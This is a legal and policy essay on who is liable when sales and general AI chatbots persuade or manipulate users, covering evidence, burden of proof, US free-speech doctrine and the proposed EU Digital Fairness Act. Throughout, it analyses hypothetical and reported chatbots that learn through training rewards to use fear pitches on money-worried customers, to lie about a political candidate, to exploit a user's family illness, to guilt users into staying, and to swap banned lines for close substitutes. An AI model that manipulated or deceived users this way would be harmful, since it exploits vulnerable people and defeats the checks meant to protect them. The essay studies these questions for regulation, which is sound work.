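The shop's legal position towards its customers barely changes. It is the trader they dealt with, and it took their $90. It can breach both the American ban on deception and the UCPD without having written the pitch. Ayres and Balkin's general principle that nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one leads to the same result.

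The developer's liability is less certain. The UCPD's definition of a trader includes anyone acting in a trader's name or on its behalf. A developer that runs the chatbot for the shop might therefore be directly liable, while one that only sells the software probably would not be. In the United States, the FTC might have to rely on the disputed theory it used against Rytr.

Ayres and Balkin would divide the duties among the companies that train a general model, adapt it and offer it to the public, with each owing the care that its role requires. Discussing defamation, they would require designers to choose training material carefully, filter and test the system, and update it when problems appear. A warning would not excuse a poor design. For the warranty chatbot, this suggests that the developer should test which tactics the reward produces, and that the shop should supply accurate product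 facts, choose a sensible target and act on complaints.

The developer is often the only company able to detect the problem. A small shop with 300 chats a year would have about 60 with customers who mention money worries. The shop would need six years to collect the 360 such chats needed to compare pitch C with plain facts. A developer that served a hundred such shops could collect them in about three weeks.

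If the law made only the shop or only the developer liable, each could blame the other, because the shop never saw the training and the developer did not choose the target. Customers would be better protected if they could claim against either company and leave the two to divide the cost. Wiley advises companies to vet their chatbot vendors, but a small shop has little power to demand a developer's test results, which is another reason to give developers duties of their own.

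### The evidence and who holds it

Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025) point out in *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* that general consumer statutes are typically reactive. These statutes do not require companies to audit their algorithms or disclose their data in advance, so an investigator depends on whatever records the companies kept.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Who usually holds it |
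|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | What the customer wrote and what the chatbot replied | Deployer, and often the developer |
| Tests of different pitches | Whether a pitch changed sales | Whichever company ran the tests |
| Reward settings | What training favoured, and whether false claims carried a penalty | Whichever company trained the system |
| Internal reports and emails | Who knew about a tactic, and when | Both companies |
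| Complaints and cancellations | Which customers felt misled | Deployer, and sometimes a regulator |

A customer normally has only his own chat. That may be enough to prove that the chatbot used pitch B on him, but not that it uses pitch C only on people with money worries, because he doesn't know what it told other customers.

Investigators can look for this selection without the shop's help by posing as customers. Two testers could send the same messages, except that one also mentions losing shifts at work. If the chatbot repeatedly gives pitch C only to that tester, a few dozen chats could be enough to show that it chooses the pitch based on money worries. The chats would not show how the pitch affects real customers, and the shop could change the system before anyone repeated the test.

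### Comparing similar customers

The best evidence of an effect comes from the period when the system was still trying different pitches. If it chose them at random, the investigator can compare sales across pitches. If not, she can match customers on what the shop had recorded before the pitch, such as the product, its price, earlier purchases and any remarks about money. She should not match on anything the pitch could have changed, such as the length of the rest of the chat. Matching cannot correct for differences missing from the records.

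This comparison becomes impossible once the system has settled on its policy, because every worried customer then receives pitch C and none receives plain facts. The investigator would see sales of 12% among worried customers and 5% among ordinary ones, who now hear pitch B, but the two groups differ in both their circumstances and their pitch. She would need the earlier records or a new trial to separate the two effects.

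The number of chats she needs depends on the size of the difference. A standard formula for comparing two sales rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, is:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *n* is the number of chats for each pitch. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size.

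This formula gives the earlier figures for comparing pitch C with plain facts: about 10,300 chats per pitch across all customers (4.8% against 4%), but only about 180 per pitch among worried customers (12% against 4%). If the investigator split all 10,000 of the shop's chats equally between the two pitches and treated all customers alike, she would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

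The investigator can test many groups instead of guessing the right one in advance. If she tested 100 groups and divided the 5% significance level by 100 to avoid being misled by chance, she would need about 420 worried customers per pitch instead of 180. A fifth of customers mention money worries, so a random trial with about 4,200 chats would contain enough of them. But the search succeeds only if money worries are among the 100 characteristics she tests and the records contain the customers' messages, not just their purchases.

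A court can accept less certainty than a researcher would. In *Moffatt*, as in most civil cases, the claimant only had to show that his account was more likely true than not. But even perfect statistics would prove only that pitch C sells more warranties, so the investigator would still have to show that the pitch was deceptive, unfair or otherwise unlawful.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Some organisations want companies to bear more of the burden of proof because companies hold most of the evidence. *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, asks that businesses prove compliance once consumers signal potential misconduct. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the European Commission has sought views on reversing the burden of proof where consumers or authorities have disproportionate difficulty obtaining information.

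The DSA Observatory, a research project on EU platform law, has proposed that traders show that their designs do not exploit consumers' digital vulnerability. A DSA Observatory policy brief (2026) also quotes a narrower version, in which the trader would have to explain anything that indicates an unfair practice and disclose the relevant evidence.

The main objection is that companies would have to prove a negative. In a press release carried by APA-OTS, *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (2026), the German e-commerce association bevh complains that the proposed DFA would require traders to prove they did not know an advertising audience included vulnerable customers. Its lawyer Elisa Rudolph expects traders to abandon targeted offers when in doubt, even those that would benefit customers. The proposal's assurance that traders need not process extra data would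 spare them some work, but it leaves unclear how they could prove that they did not know.

Proving that a pitch is harmless can also take far more data than proving that it works. Suppose a pitch has no effect on a group in which 4% of customers buy. To have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of one percentage point or more, with 95% confidence, the shop would need about 6,000 chats per pitch. It would then have to repeat the test for every other group, and the number of groups has no natural limit.

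The narrower version largely avoids this difficulty because the company has to explain only one specific finding. American law on lending discrimination, as Gillis and colleagues describe it, offers a model. A claimant first shows that a practice has worse results for a protected group. The lender must then give a business justification, and the claimant can answer that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose.

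In the warranty case, a regulator would first show that the chatbot gives pitch C mainly to people with money worries. The shop would then have to disclose its tests and explain the pattern, perhaps by arguing that these customers need cover most. The regulator could reply that plain facts would inform these customers just as well. A shop with a good reason for the pattern could explain it without testing every possible group of customers.

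Courts can already fill some gaps in proof by assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. The tribunal in *Moffatt* did this when Air Canada did not disclose what the bereavement fare would have been, and it accepted the C$380 per flight that an airline employee had quoted by telephone. A court could draw a similar inference if the shop withheld its sales tests. But the inference would be of little use against a shop that had never run tests, unless the law required it to test its chatbot and keep the results.

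## Persuasion outside commerce, and the limits set by free speech

Every claim against the appliance shop depends on the shop having been selling something. Suppose instead that a woman asks a general assistant how to register to vote. Over the next week it talks her into supporting one of two candidates for mayor, but she buys nothing as a result. The assistant tells her that the other candidate plans to close the local hospital, which is false. It also keeps bringing up her mother's illness, which she had mentioned in passing.

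### Where consumer law stops

Section 5 covers practices "in or affecting commerce", and most of the UCPD depends on a transactional decision. Voting, joining a church and coming to believe that fasting cures diabetes are not purchases. The company behind the assistant is still a trader, so consumer law applies to what it promises about its product. If it advertised the assistant as politically neutral but trained it to favour one party, a regulator could challenge the advertisement. Without such a promise, consumer law would be hard to use against the claim about the hospital.

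A human canvasser could say the same things on the woman's doorstep. With a few exceptions, people may legally lie to one another about politics, religion and health, or play on one another's feelings, as long as they aren't after money.

| Exception | What it forbids | Difficulty when a chatbot is the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | False statements of fact that damage someone's reputation | American public figures must prove that the speaker knew of the falsehood or recklessly disregarded the truth |
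| Fraud | Lies that obtain money or property | Perhaps nobody at the company knew of the lie, and often no money changes hands |
| Threats | Serious threats of unlawful violence | American criminal law requires at least recklessness about how the words will sound |
| Election rules | Often, misleading people about when, where or how to vote; in Britain, also false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct | Many of these rules require a purpose or intent |

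The claim about the hospital probably fits none of these, because it concerns a rival's policy. The remarks about the woman's mother certainly fit none of them. Even defamation law applies only to statements of fact, so it doesn't cover mockery or emotional pressure.

Defamation cases against AI companies show how much it matters that no human made the statement. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely described a radio host as an embezzler. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the host could not prove that the company was negligent, or that it knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses the activist Robby Starbuck's libel suit against Google and its "sensational" theory of how to prove such knowledge or recklessness.

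Fraud law has a special rule for religious claims. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), the leaders of a religious movement raised money by claiming to heal the sick. The Supreme Court held that a jury could decide whether they honestly believed their religious claims, but not whether the claims were true. A chatbot that preaches and asks for donations may have no beliefs for a jury to examine, so a court would have to ask what the people behind it believed.

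A general ban on deception or manipulation by chatbots would therefore be stricter than the rule for people. Lawmakers might have good reasons for a stricter rule, but in the United States it would also have to satisfy the First Amendment.

### Commercial speech and protected lies

The Supreme Court gives advertising less protection than other speech. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), which concerned a ban on an electricity company's promotional advertising, a court first asks whether the speech is misleading or promotes something illegal. If so, the First Amendment doesn't protect it. Otherwise, the government must show that it has a substantial interest and that the restriction directly advances this interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

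Pitch B, the unsupported claim about regret, would probably fail at the first step. Pitch C, the fear pitch, would have some protection if it omits nothing important. A law that stopped shops from mentioning repair bills would probably be too broad, but one that stopped them from selecting customers by their money worries would have a better chance of being upheld.

Advertising receives less protection because courts originally protected it for the sake of buyers, who don't benefit from being misled. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), the Court struck down a ban on advertising prescription drug prices because buyers had an interest in knowing them. *The Disembodied First Amendment* (2023) urges courts to return to this concern for human consumers and to abandon later theories that protect corporate speakers or information for its own sake.

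Charging for a chatbot doesn't turn its political talk into commercial speech. Novels and newspapers are fully protected even though publishers sell them. A monthly subscription therefore would not bring the assistant's argument about the hospital under *Central Hudson*.

Outside commerce, free speech law often protects even deliberate lies. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a law that made such lies a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck the law down six to three. Four of the six justices rejected the idea that falsehood alone removes protection, though they accepted that the government may punish lies that obtain money or other benefits. The other two would have allowed narrower laws against harmful lies, but warned that prosecuting political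 lies is especially dangerous because it could change the result of an election.

The Court was similarly protective of health advice in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Colorado had banned "conversion therapy" for minors, treatment intended to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. SCOTUSblog reports that the justices ruled 8–1 on 31 March 2026 that the ban discriminated by viewpoint when applied to a counsellor who only talks to her clients. They told the lower courts to apply *strict scrutiny*, under which a law survives only if it is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

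Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) expects the ruling to affect other regulation of medical practice. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* objects that the ruling weakens the states' power to protect children by treating a professional's words as the expression of a view when they are part of providing care. After *Chiles*, a law that barred chatbots from encouraging one particular medical belief would be very hard to defend. A law against certain methods of persuasion, whatever the belief, would avoid the charge of viewpoint discrimination, but a court might still apply strict scrutiny if officials had to read the words to decide whether someone had broken the law.

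### Whether a chatbot's output is anyone's speech

These protections matter only if a chatbot's output counts as speech. The question arose in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit brought by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself after months of intimate conversations with a companion chatbot. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to decide that the chatbot's words were speech at that early stage of the case. She let claims about the product's design go ahead.

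The judge left open whether chatbot output is speech, though some reports treat her order as a ruling that it isn't. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the order.

Conway relied partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in the social media case *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which The Volokh Conspiracy reprints in part. Barrett thought the First Amendment protects a platform that builds an algorithm to delete messages its owners dislike, since the algorithm carries out their choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that simply shows each person whatever it predicts they will like.

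Barrett's distinction applies directly to tactics that a system learns. A company that deliberately makes its assistant argue for a party is expressing a view. It has a much weaker claim to be the speaker when its system discovers that talking about a sick mother wins votes, because the company did not choose that tactic.

Clay Calvert replies in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that Barrett was discussing how platforms arrange and remove other people's posts, whereas a chatbot produces new words. He adds that the right at stake in *Garcia* belonged to users, so looking for an editor made little sense. The free-speech group FIRE objects in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early decisions on a new technology can become the default for decades. The digital rights group EFF argues that both a chatbot's creators and its users express themselves through their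 choices.

The companies' best argument is that their users have a right to listen. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans ask the post office for "communist political propaganda" sent from abroad. The people who wanted to read it had First Amendment rights, even if the foreign governments that sent it did not. Daniel Lyons applies this reasoning to chatbots in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026). A patient who asks about a diagnosis, or a tenant who asks about her rights, loses something if the government blocks the answer, whoever wrote it. Lyons accepts that governments can still regulate chatbots if the regulations pass the usual constitutional tests.

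Dobson Santiago, in *The Listener's First Amendment* (2026), also starts from the listener's right but worries that it could defeat every rule about any product that produces words. He would limit the right to the ideas and information a system communicates, leaving legislatures and courts free to deal with the system's design. He admits that this line is fragile. A lawnmower without a blade guard is defective whatever it communicates, but when a chatbot uses manipulative language to hold a lonely teenager's attention, the defect is what it tells him. If the chatbot learned the tactic in training, a law could at least regulate the reward used to train it, which is a number and not a message to anyone. A company could still object if the law's only purpose was to change what the chatbot says.

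Newer cases may provide an answer. OpenAI faces three suits in a Florida federal court over a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that one plaintiff disputes the company's First Amendment defence.

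In August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose ruled against several large technology companies in a case that did not involve chatbots. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticises the ruling, describes it as giving First Amendment protection to a platform's decision to block speech but not to its recommendations. If other courts follow the ruling, they may also be reluctant to protect software that picks arguments by predicting what will persuade each user.

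Florida's suit against OpenAI largely avoids the free speech problem, because it accuses the company of deceptive marketing as well as harmful conversations. A false statement about ChatGPT's safety is commercial speech, which the First Amendment does not protect if it misleads. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks the suit probably offers a "plaintiff's playbook" against chatbot companies and shows lawmakers which alleged problems they might ban. A state that made the conversations themselves a statutory offence would lose the advantage of targeting commercial speech.

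### The case against a wider ban

If a legislature nevertheless banned manipulation by chatbots in every kind of conversation, a company would first have to know what the ban covered. El-Sayed and colleagues, who defined manipulative outputs for this kind of system, concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". The remark about the illness of the woman's mother could be manipulative or helpful, depending on whether the rival candidate really planned to close the hospital. If he did, the illness would be an excellent reason to vote against him.

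A company that cannot tell which speech is illegal will avoid lawful speech as well. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for TechFreedom, cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court reversed a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book. The Court reasoned that a seller liable for the contents of every book on his shelves would stock fewer of them, and the public would lose lawful books too. A chatbot company can protect itself even more easily, by having its assistant refuse to discuss elections, religion or medicine.

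The best reply is that the company knows far more than its users do. It can see which arguments its system uses on whom, and what happens afterwards, while the woman sees only her own conversation. A law could restrict how the company uses that information. For example, it might prohibit rewarding a system for changing users' political opinions, or choosing political arguments based on a user's inferred fears. An engineer could follow either rule without a theory of manipulation. But human campaigns routinely test their messages on voters, so the law would prohibit AI systems from doing something that is normal for people.

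Vagueness also gives officials power. Barthold asks readers to imagine their political opponents controlling chatbots, and EFF warns that without First Amendment protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. Some supporters of regulation share this fear. Megan Iorio, a lawyer at EPIC, one of the groups behind the model chatbot bill with strict liability, spoke at a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel (2026). She called official control of viewpoints probably the largest First Amendment danger in this area. She also thought many of the things developers do to create a chatbot are not expressive.

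Private companies have power over public opinion too. *First Amendment Governance* argues that dominant companies that control the means of communication can themselves threaten free speech. One assistant may talk to more voters than all the canvassers in a country. If hidden persuasion moved support for a policy by 1 percentage point, as it did in the trial by Velez and colleagues, that would be 100,000 people among ten million users. But a national newspaper also reaches many people, and in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) the Supreme Court would not let Florida force newspapers to print candidates' replies, despite evidence that a few owners dominated the market.

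The privacy of a chat is a better argument than its scale. A rival can answer a newspaper editorial, but nobody else hears what the assistant tells the woman about the hospital. American law already takes privacy into account when lawyers solicit clients in person. In *Ohralik* (1978), a lawyer visited an 18-year-old in hospital after a car crash and persuaded her to hire him. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to discipline him, partly because such conversations happen out of public view and press people to decide quickly, with no one there to correct what they hear.

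On the same day, in *In re Primus*, the Court protected a lawyer who had written to a woman offering free help from a civil liberties group. This lawyer sent a letter, while the lawyer in *Ohralik* applied pressure in person, but the Court also stressed that her offer was political expression and his was business. *Ohralik* therefore gives a state more support for regulating pitch C than for regulating the talk about the mayor. For political talk, the privacy problem is a stronger reason to let outsiders see what chatbots tell people than to let officials judge it.

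A wide ban would also discourage persuasion that people want. El-Sayed and colleagues note widespread demand for it in coaching and weight management. A chatbot that helps someone stop smoking might tell him not to throw away eleven smoke-free days. This uses people's bias towards minding a loss more than they value the same gain, and it may work better than another statistic about lung cancer. Barthold makes a similar complaint about a New York bill, S7263, which would bar chatbots from giving "substantive" advice that amounts to practising medicine or law without a licence. He expects it to suppress ordinary explanations of treatments and statutes, and to do the most harm to people who can't afford a professional.

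Listeners' own interests help to separate these cases. The smoker asked for the pressure and can stop it, while the woman only wanted to know how to register. A law could exempt persuasion towards a goal that the user has chosen. That exemption would not cover persuading someone who holds a false belief and has not asked anyone to change it. A chatbot can still argue openly with evidence, which Hackenburg and colleagues found more persuasive than moral appeals or stories, though a cautious company might avoid the subject.

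Norton, a law professor, describes in *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners* the view of Ron Collins and David Skover that the law should protect robotic speech because it is so useful to human listeners. On that view, the case for protection is weak when a system works against its listener. Norton has argued separately that manipulation causes a different kind of harm from coercion and deception, and that preventing this harm can justify carefully tailored laws. She suggests that manipulative interfaces, data collection and algorithms may count as conduct, which the government can regulate more freely than speech, but she thinks some regulation can survive even if courts treat manipulative practices as speech.

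Norton's argument is most convincing where the listener's interest is easy to identify. People buying a washing machine do not want to overpay, and people seeking medical advice do not want to become ill. In politics, people disagree about what is good for voters, and a state that claims to protect voters from bad arguments is often deciding which arguments are bad. The argument therefore supports a narrow law on commercial and medical manipulation much better than a general one.

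### How Europe weighs expression against other rights

European courts focus instead on whether a restriction on expression is justified. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, but allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary in a democratic society for aims such as health or the rights of others. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights similarly requires restrictions to be proportionate. A European court can therefore accept that a chatbot's output is expression, give political argument strong protection, and still uphold a limit on the output. It can weigh the user's interests without first deciding who the speaker was.

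The right to freedom of expression in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights still limits what European governments can do. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), a man had received a suspended prison sentence for handing out, during an election campaign, a forged newspaper which reported that the president had died. The European Court of Human Rights found that Ukraine had violated his freedom of expression. It held that Article 10 does not forbid people to spread information even if they strongly suspect that it is untrue.

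France has gone further than most American states could. Since 2018, French judges have been able to order measures against false claims in the three months before a national election, but only if someone spreads them deliberately, on a massive scale, and by artificial or automated means. The country's Constitutional Council added that the falsehood and the risk to the vote must both be obvious. The law is a poor fit for private chats, because an assistant may tell each of a million voters something slightly different without anyone having spread those claims deliberately.

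The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation also applies outside trade, so a company could break it with a chatbot that sells nothing. In practice, the ban would protect the man with diabetes far better than the voter. If a chatbot manipulated him into giving up insulin, he could suffer significant physical harm. It is difficult to say what significant harm the voter suffers by choosing one mayor over another, unless the talk about her mother also damages her health. The harm requirement therefore excludes most political argument from the ban, which is a good reason to keep the requirement.

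Two other EU rules deal with elections. The AI Act classes systems intended to influence voting as high-risk, which will bring duties on testing and records. A separate 2024 regulation requires political advertisements to carry labels naming their sponsors, and it prohibits profiling people by sensitive data, such as their political opinions, to target these advertisements online. That regulation covers messages from political actors and other messages designed to influence a vote. A party that ran its own persuasive chatbot could fall under both laws, but a general assistant that had come to favour one party because users rewarded agreement might fall under neither, since nobody intended or designed it to influence a vote.

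### Rules for political conversations

**Disclosure** is the easiest option to defend. The law could require a chatbot to reveal at the start that a campaign has paid for it, or that its operator has instructed it to favour one side. This would tell listeners something they cannot find out for themselves, without restricting what the chatbot can argue. Experiments give some support. A general warning made people harder to persuade about politics, although "Sponsored" labels did little to help book buyers. Barthold accepts that the American government has room to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial settings, but the rules are unclear elsewhere. Cohen reports the conventional wisdom that American courts would quickly strike down most laws on electoral manipulation, especially those that go beyond disclosure of advertising spending.

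Disclosure helps little when the assistant learned the tactic in training. The company gave no instruction and took no payment, so it has nothing to disclose until someone tests the system. It could publish tests of how often the assistant moves people towards each political party, but experts would disagree about which result is neutral.

**A duty of accuracy** would deal with the false claim about the hospital, but it would also give someone the power to decide political truth. A federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false campaign statements in 2016, and a version limited to chatbots would raise many of the same objections. The duty is much safer for facts with an official answer, such as polling dates and identification rules. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court did not doubt that states may prohibit messages "intended to mislead voters" about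 voting procedures. A chatbot's error may involve no intent, so a legislature would do better to require companies to check these answers or send users to the election office.

**No special rule** would leave voters with existing election rules and the law on defamation, fraud and threats. This option treats people and machines alike and gives officials no new power over argument. The small effect Velez and colleagues found also suggests that a general assistant may not covertly sway many voters. But that trial tested one topic over eight weeks, and outsiders are unlikely to notice if a widely used assistant sways more people.

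On present evidence, lawmakers have good grounds to require AI systems to disclose any political aims they pursue for payment or on instruction, and to answer accurately about how to vote. They also have good grounds not to regulate other political argument. The woman would then know whether a campaign was using the assistant to persuade her, and could rely on what it told her about registering. She would have no legal remedy for the lie about the hospital, just as she has none against the canvasser.

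## What marketing rules would have to change

Lawmakers have more freedom to regulate the appliance shop than an assistant that talks about a mayoral election. Free speech law protects sales talk less than political talk, and people disagree less about what a buyer needs. Consumer law already covers pitch B, the unsupported claim about regret, but it may not cover pitch C, the fear pitch. Lawmakers also wrote most of that law before software could place an order.

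### The argument for leaving the law alone

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that lawmakers should rarely respond to a new technology with new rules. He describes a cycle, repeated from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then pass laws that suit it badly. In his view, the general law on fraud and harm already covers misleading design, and judges can apply it case by case. He accepts that the law must sometimes change, but wants the changes to be modest and general.

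Dickinson gives several reasons for caution. A legislature that writes rules for sales chatbots has to guess how such systems will develop. The largest technology companies have the most to gain from influencing those rules, and their smaller rivals may be unable to afford compliance. Agencies also find it slow and legally risky to revise a rule, so an early mistake can last for years. In an earlier article, he criticised "tech-first" statutes, which ban a kind of interface instead of banning deception directly. One example is a 2020 amendment to California's privacy law that stops companies from using dark patterns to obtain consent.

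EU law requires online shops to make customers expressly acknowledge, usually by clicking a button, that they are agreeing to pay. A newer rule requires an online function for withdrawing from a contract. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Busch (2026) points out that some AI agents deal directly with a shop's software and never encounter a button. Busch suggests that lawmakers may need to add an equivalent for software, such as a "withdrawal API". A general duty to make withdrawal easy would not have needed this addition.

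The UK has so far relied on its general rules. In March 2026 its consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), published a research paper on AI agents and a guide for businesses that use them. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* notes that neither document defines "agentic AI". This matters little, because the guide applies existing consumer law, which bans businesses from misleading, manipulating or unduly pressuring consumers. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) explains that the ban applies whether a person, an algorithm or the design of an interface is the cause. According to Davey and Derkacz, of the law firm Cripps, the guide is not itself law, but it shows how the CMA intends to enforce the law. The CMA will not accept a system's autonomy or complexity as a mitigating factor.

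A British shop therefore could not excuse pitch B by saying that its chatbot had learned the line on its own. But the guide cannot make pitch C unlawful if the statute doesn't. The UK's rules are based on the UCPD, so the fear pitch raises much the same doubts there as in the EU.

Industry made a similar case against new EU rules. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok told the European Commission that existing law already dealt with the harms in question. Germany's advisory council on consumer affairs (SVRV) answered in *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that enforcement can only be as good as the rules. It gave the example of Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which bans dark patterns but leaves unclear which cases the ban covers.

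Dickinson's argument is strong for pitch B and weaker for pitch C. Law that develops case by case depends on people noticing an injury and complaining about it. A passenger knows when an elevator has fallen, but a customer who gets pitch C reads one truthful sentence about repair bills and doesn't know that the system chose it because he sounded worried about money.

### Judging sellers by what their customers understood

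An official who reads advertisements and decides which are misleading cannot keep up with a system that writes thousands of versions. Willis would therefore judge a firm by what its customers understood and require it to design fairly. The Portuguese consumer association DECO (2025) proposed a similar principle for EU law, "fairness by design and by default".

In the warranty example, an outside tester could phone a random sample of buyers a week after the sale and ask how long the manufacturer's guarantee lasts and what the warranty adds to it. The law might require 80% of buyers to answer correctly. Even a fairly small shop could afford to have 100 buyers surveyed, which would give a result accurate to within about eight percentage points. The test does not depend on anyone's intent. It also leaves the shop free to change its sales talk, so it is closer to Dickinson's ideal of a general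 rule than most proposals for regulating chatbots are.

The tester would have to examine groups of buyers separately. Suppose 95% of the shop's 400 ordinary buyers understand the warranty but only 60% of its 240 worried buyers do. The overall result is 82%, so the shop passes.

A test of understanding would also miss most of what is wrong with pitch C, because a man who bought the warranty out of fear may know exactly what it covers. The duty of fair design is broad enough to include this pitch, but a court would then have to decide what counts as fair, the question existing law leaves unanswered.

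### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), COM(2026) 1100, describes a two-part proposal that keeps the general bans and adds specific ones. The Commission's earlier review of consumer law, the Fitness Check, had found that rules based on broad principles gave businesses enough certainty but that gaps remained.

The first part of the proposal would turn the UCPD into a regulation. It would keep the directive's general clause, its bans on misleading and aggressive practices, and its list of practices that are always unfair. Each member state had to write the directive into its own law, which produced 27 versions, whereas a regulation applies directly. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, enforcement is the more important reason for the change, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply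 directly. Under the proposal and a companion law, the Commission could investigate widespread infringements itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Central enforcement would suit tactics that a model has learned, because a developer may supply the same model to shops in every member state, while each national authority receives only the complaints from its own country.

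The second part is a new chapter on "digital fairness" with nearly twenty specific obligations, covering dark patterns, influencers, personalised advertising and prices, games, addictive design, subscriptions and AI agents. A breach of any of them would automatically count as an unfair practice, so a regulator would not also have to show that the practice meets the general clause's test. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act's title is misleading, since the regulation would also govern offline sales. The carried-over bans would apply to a shop's human salespeople as well as its chatbot.

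The Commission estimates in its impact assessment that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time, according to Domínguez de Olazábal's *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026). In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC estimates that unfair digital practices cause at least €7.9 billion of financial harm a year. Both figures concern online business in general, so they are weak evidence about chatbots.

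The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text and may change it substantially. The rules would apply twelve months after the regulation enters into force. That is a short time for traders across the EU to redesign their interfaces, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

### Vulnerability by circumstance and the decision to stay

The proposal's new definition of vulnerable consumers would affect the hardest cases. The UCPD's current article on vulnerable groups refers to infirmity, age and credulity. The new Article 5(3) would refer to disability, age, credulity, or any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".

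This would help a customer who lost his job yesterday, and perhaps the man whose kitchen has just flooded. It might not help someone with ordinary money worries, since the shop could reply that most people on a tight budget judge purchases well. The new wording is therefore narrower than Helberger's view that almost anyone can be vulnerable in a digital market. The limit benefits honest sellers, who need not treat every customer as vulnerable.

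The second change concerns companion apps. Article 3(3) would make clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, as Sibony and colleagues explain. At present, only the Commission's guidance supports that reading. An operator could no longer argue that its app's messages urging a user to stay fall outside consumer law because the user buys nothing. A regulator would still have to prove the other elements of the general clause.

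### Whether a conversation is an interface

Article 10, the proposal's broadest new ban, would prohibit traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. The wording comes from Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the UCPD covers. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface.

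An annex would list designs that are always unlawful. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported two days before publication that a draft listed ten. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) gives the example of a false claim that a product has almost sold out. The Commission could later add to the list without a new law.

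A ban on manipulation seems to fit pitch C, but it applies only if the chatbot's conversation is part of an online interface. The Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps. Under a similar definition, the warranty chatbot is an interface, and the shop operates it whenever a customer writes to it.

The shop's lawyer could answer that the ban concerns design, while a sales pitch is content. The German industry association Bitkom (2025) quotes the Fitness Check's definition of dark patterns, which refers to the "structure, design, or functionalities" of interfaces. Buttons, menus and default settings easily fit that definition. If every sentence on a screen counted as design, Article 10 would cover nearly all online advertising, and the general clause would rarely be needed online.

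A court could avoid both extremes by distinguishing a message from the program that selects it. A remark about repair bills is content, whether it appears on a poster or in a chat. A program that shows the remark only to customers who sound short of money is a function of the chatbot, and the shop or its developer can change it. On this reading, Article 10 could cover how pitch C was selected without forbidding anyone to mention a repair bill. Parliament could settle this by adding that an interface includes how a system generates and selects messages. Otherwise, the first company to face such a case will probably spend much of it disputing what "interface" means.

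Sibony and colleagues welcome the Commission's power under Article 10 to extend the list, but object that it covers only the sections on digital practices. They want the Commission to be able to update the whole list, whatever the technology. If conversation does not count as interface design, the Commission could not use Article 10 to add an AI companion's guilt-inducing farewell to the list.

A list of banned tactics would work better for some tactics than for others. The Commission could describe in the list a plea that leaving will hurt the companion, but it could hardly ban truthful statements about repair costs, because many customers need to hear them. A system can also replace a banned line with a close substitute, as the booking chatbot of Williams and colleagues did when it began to talk users out of booking. Article 29 of the proposal bans conduct that undermines compliance with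 the new chapter, but using an unlisted substitute may not undermine compliance.

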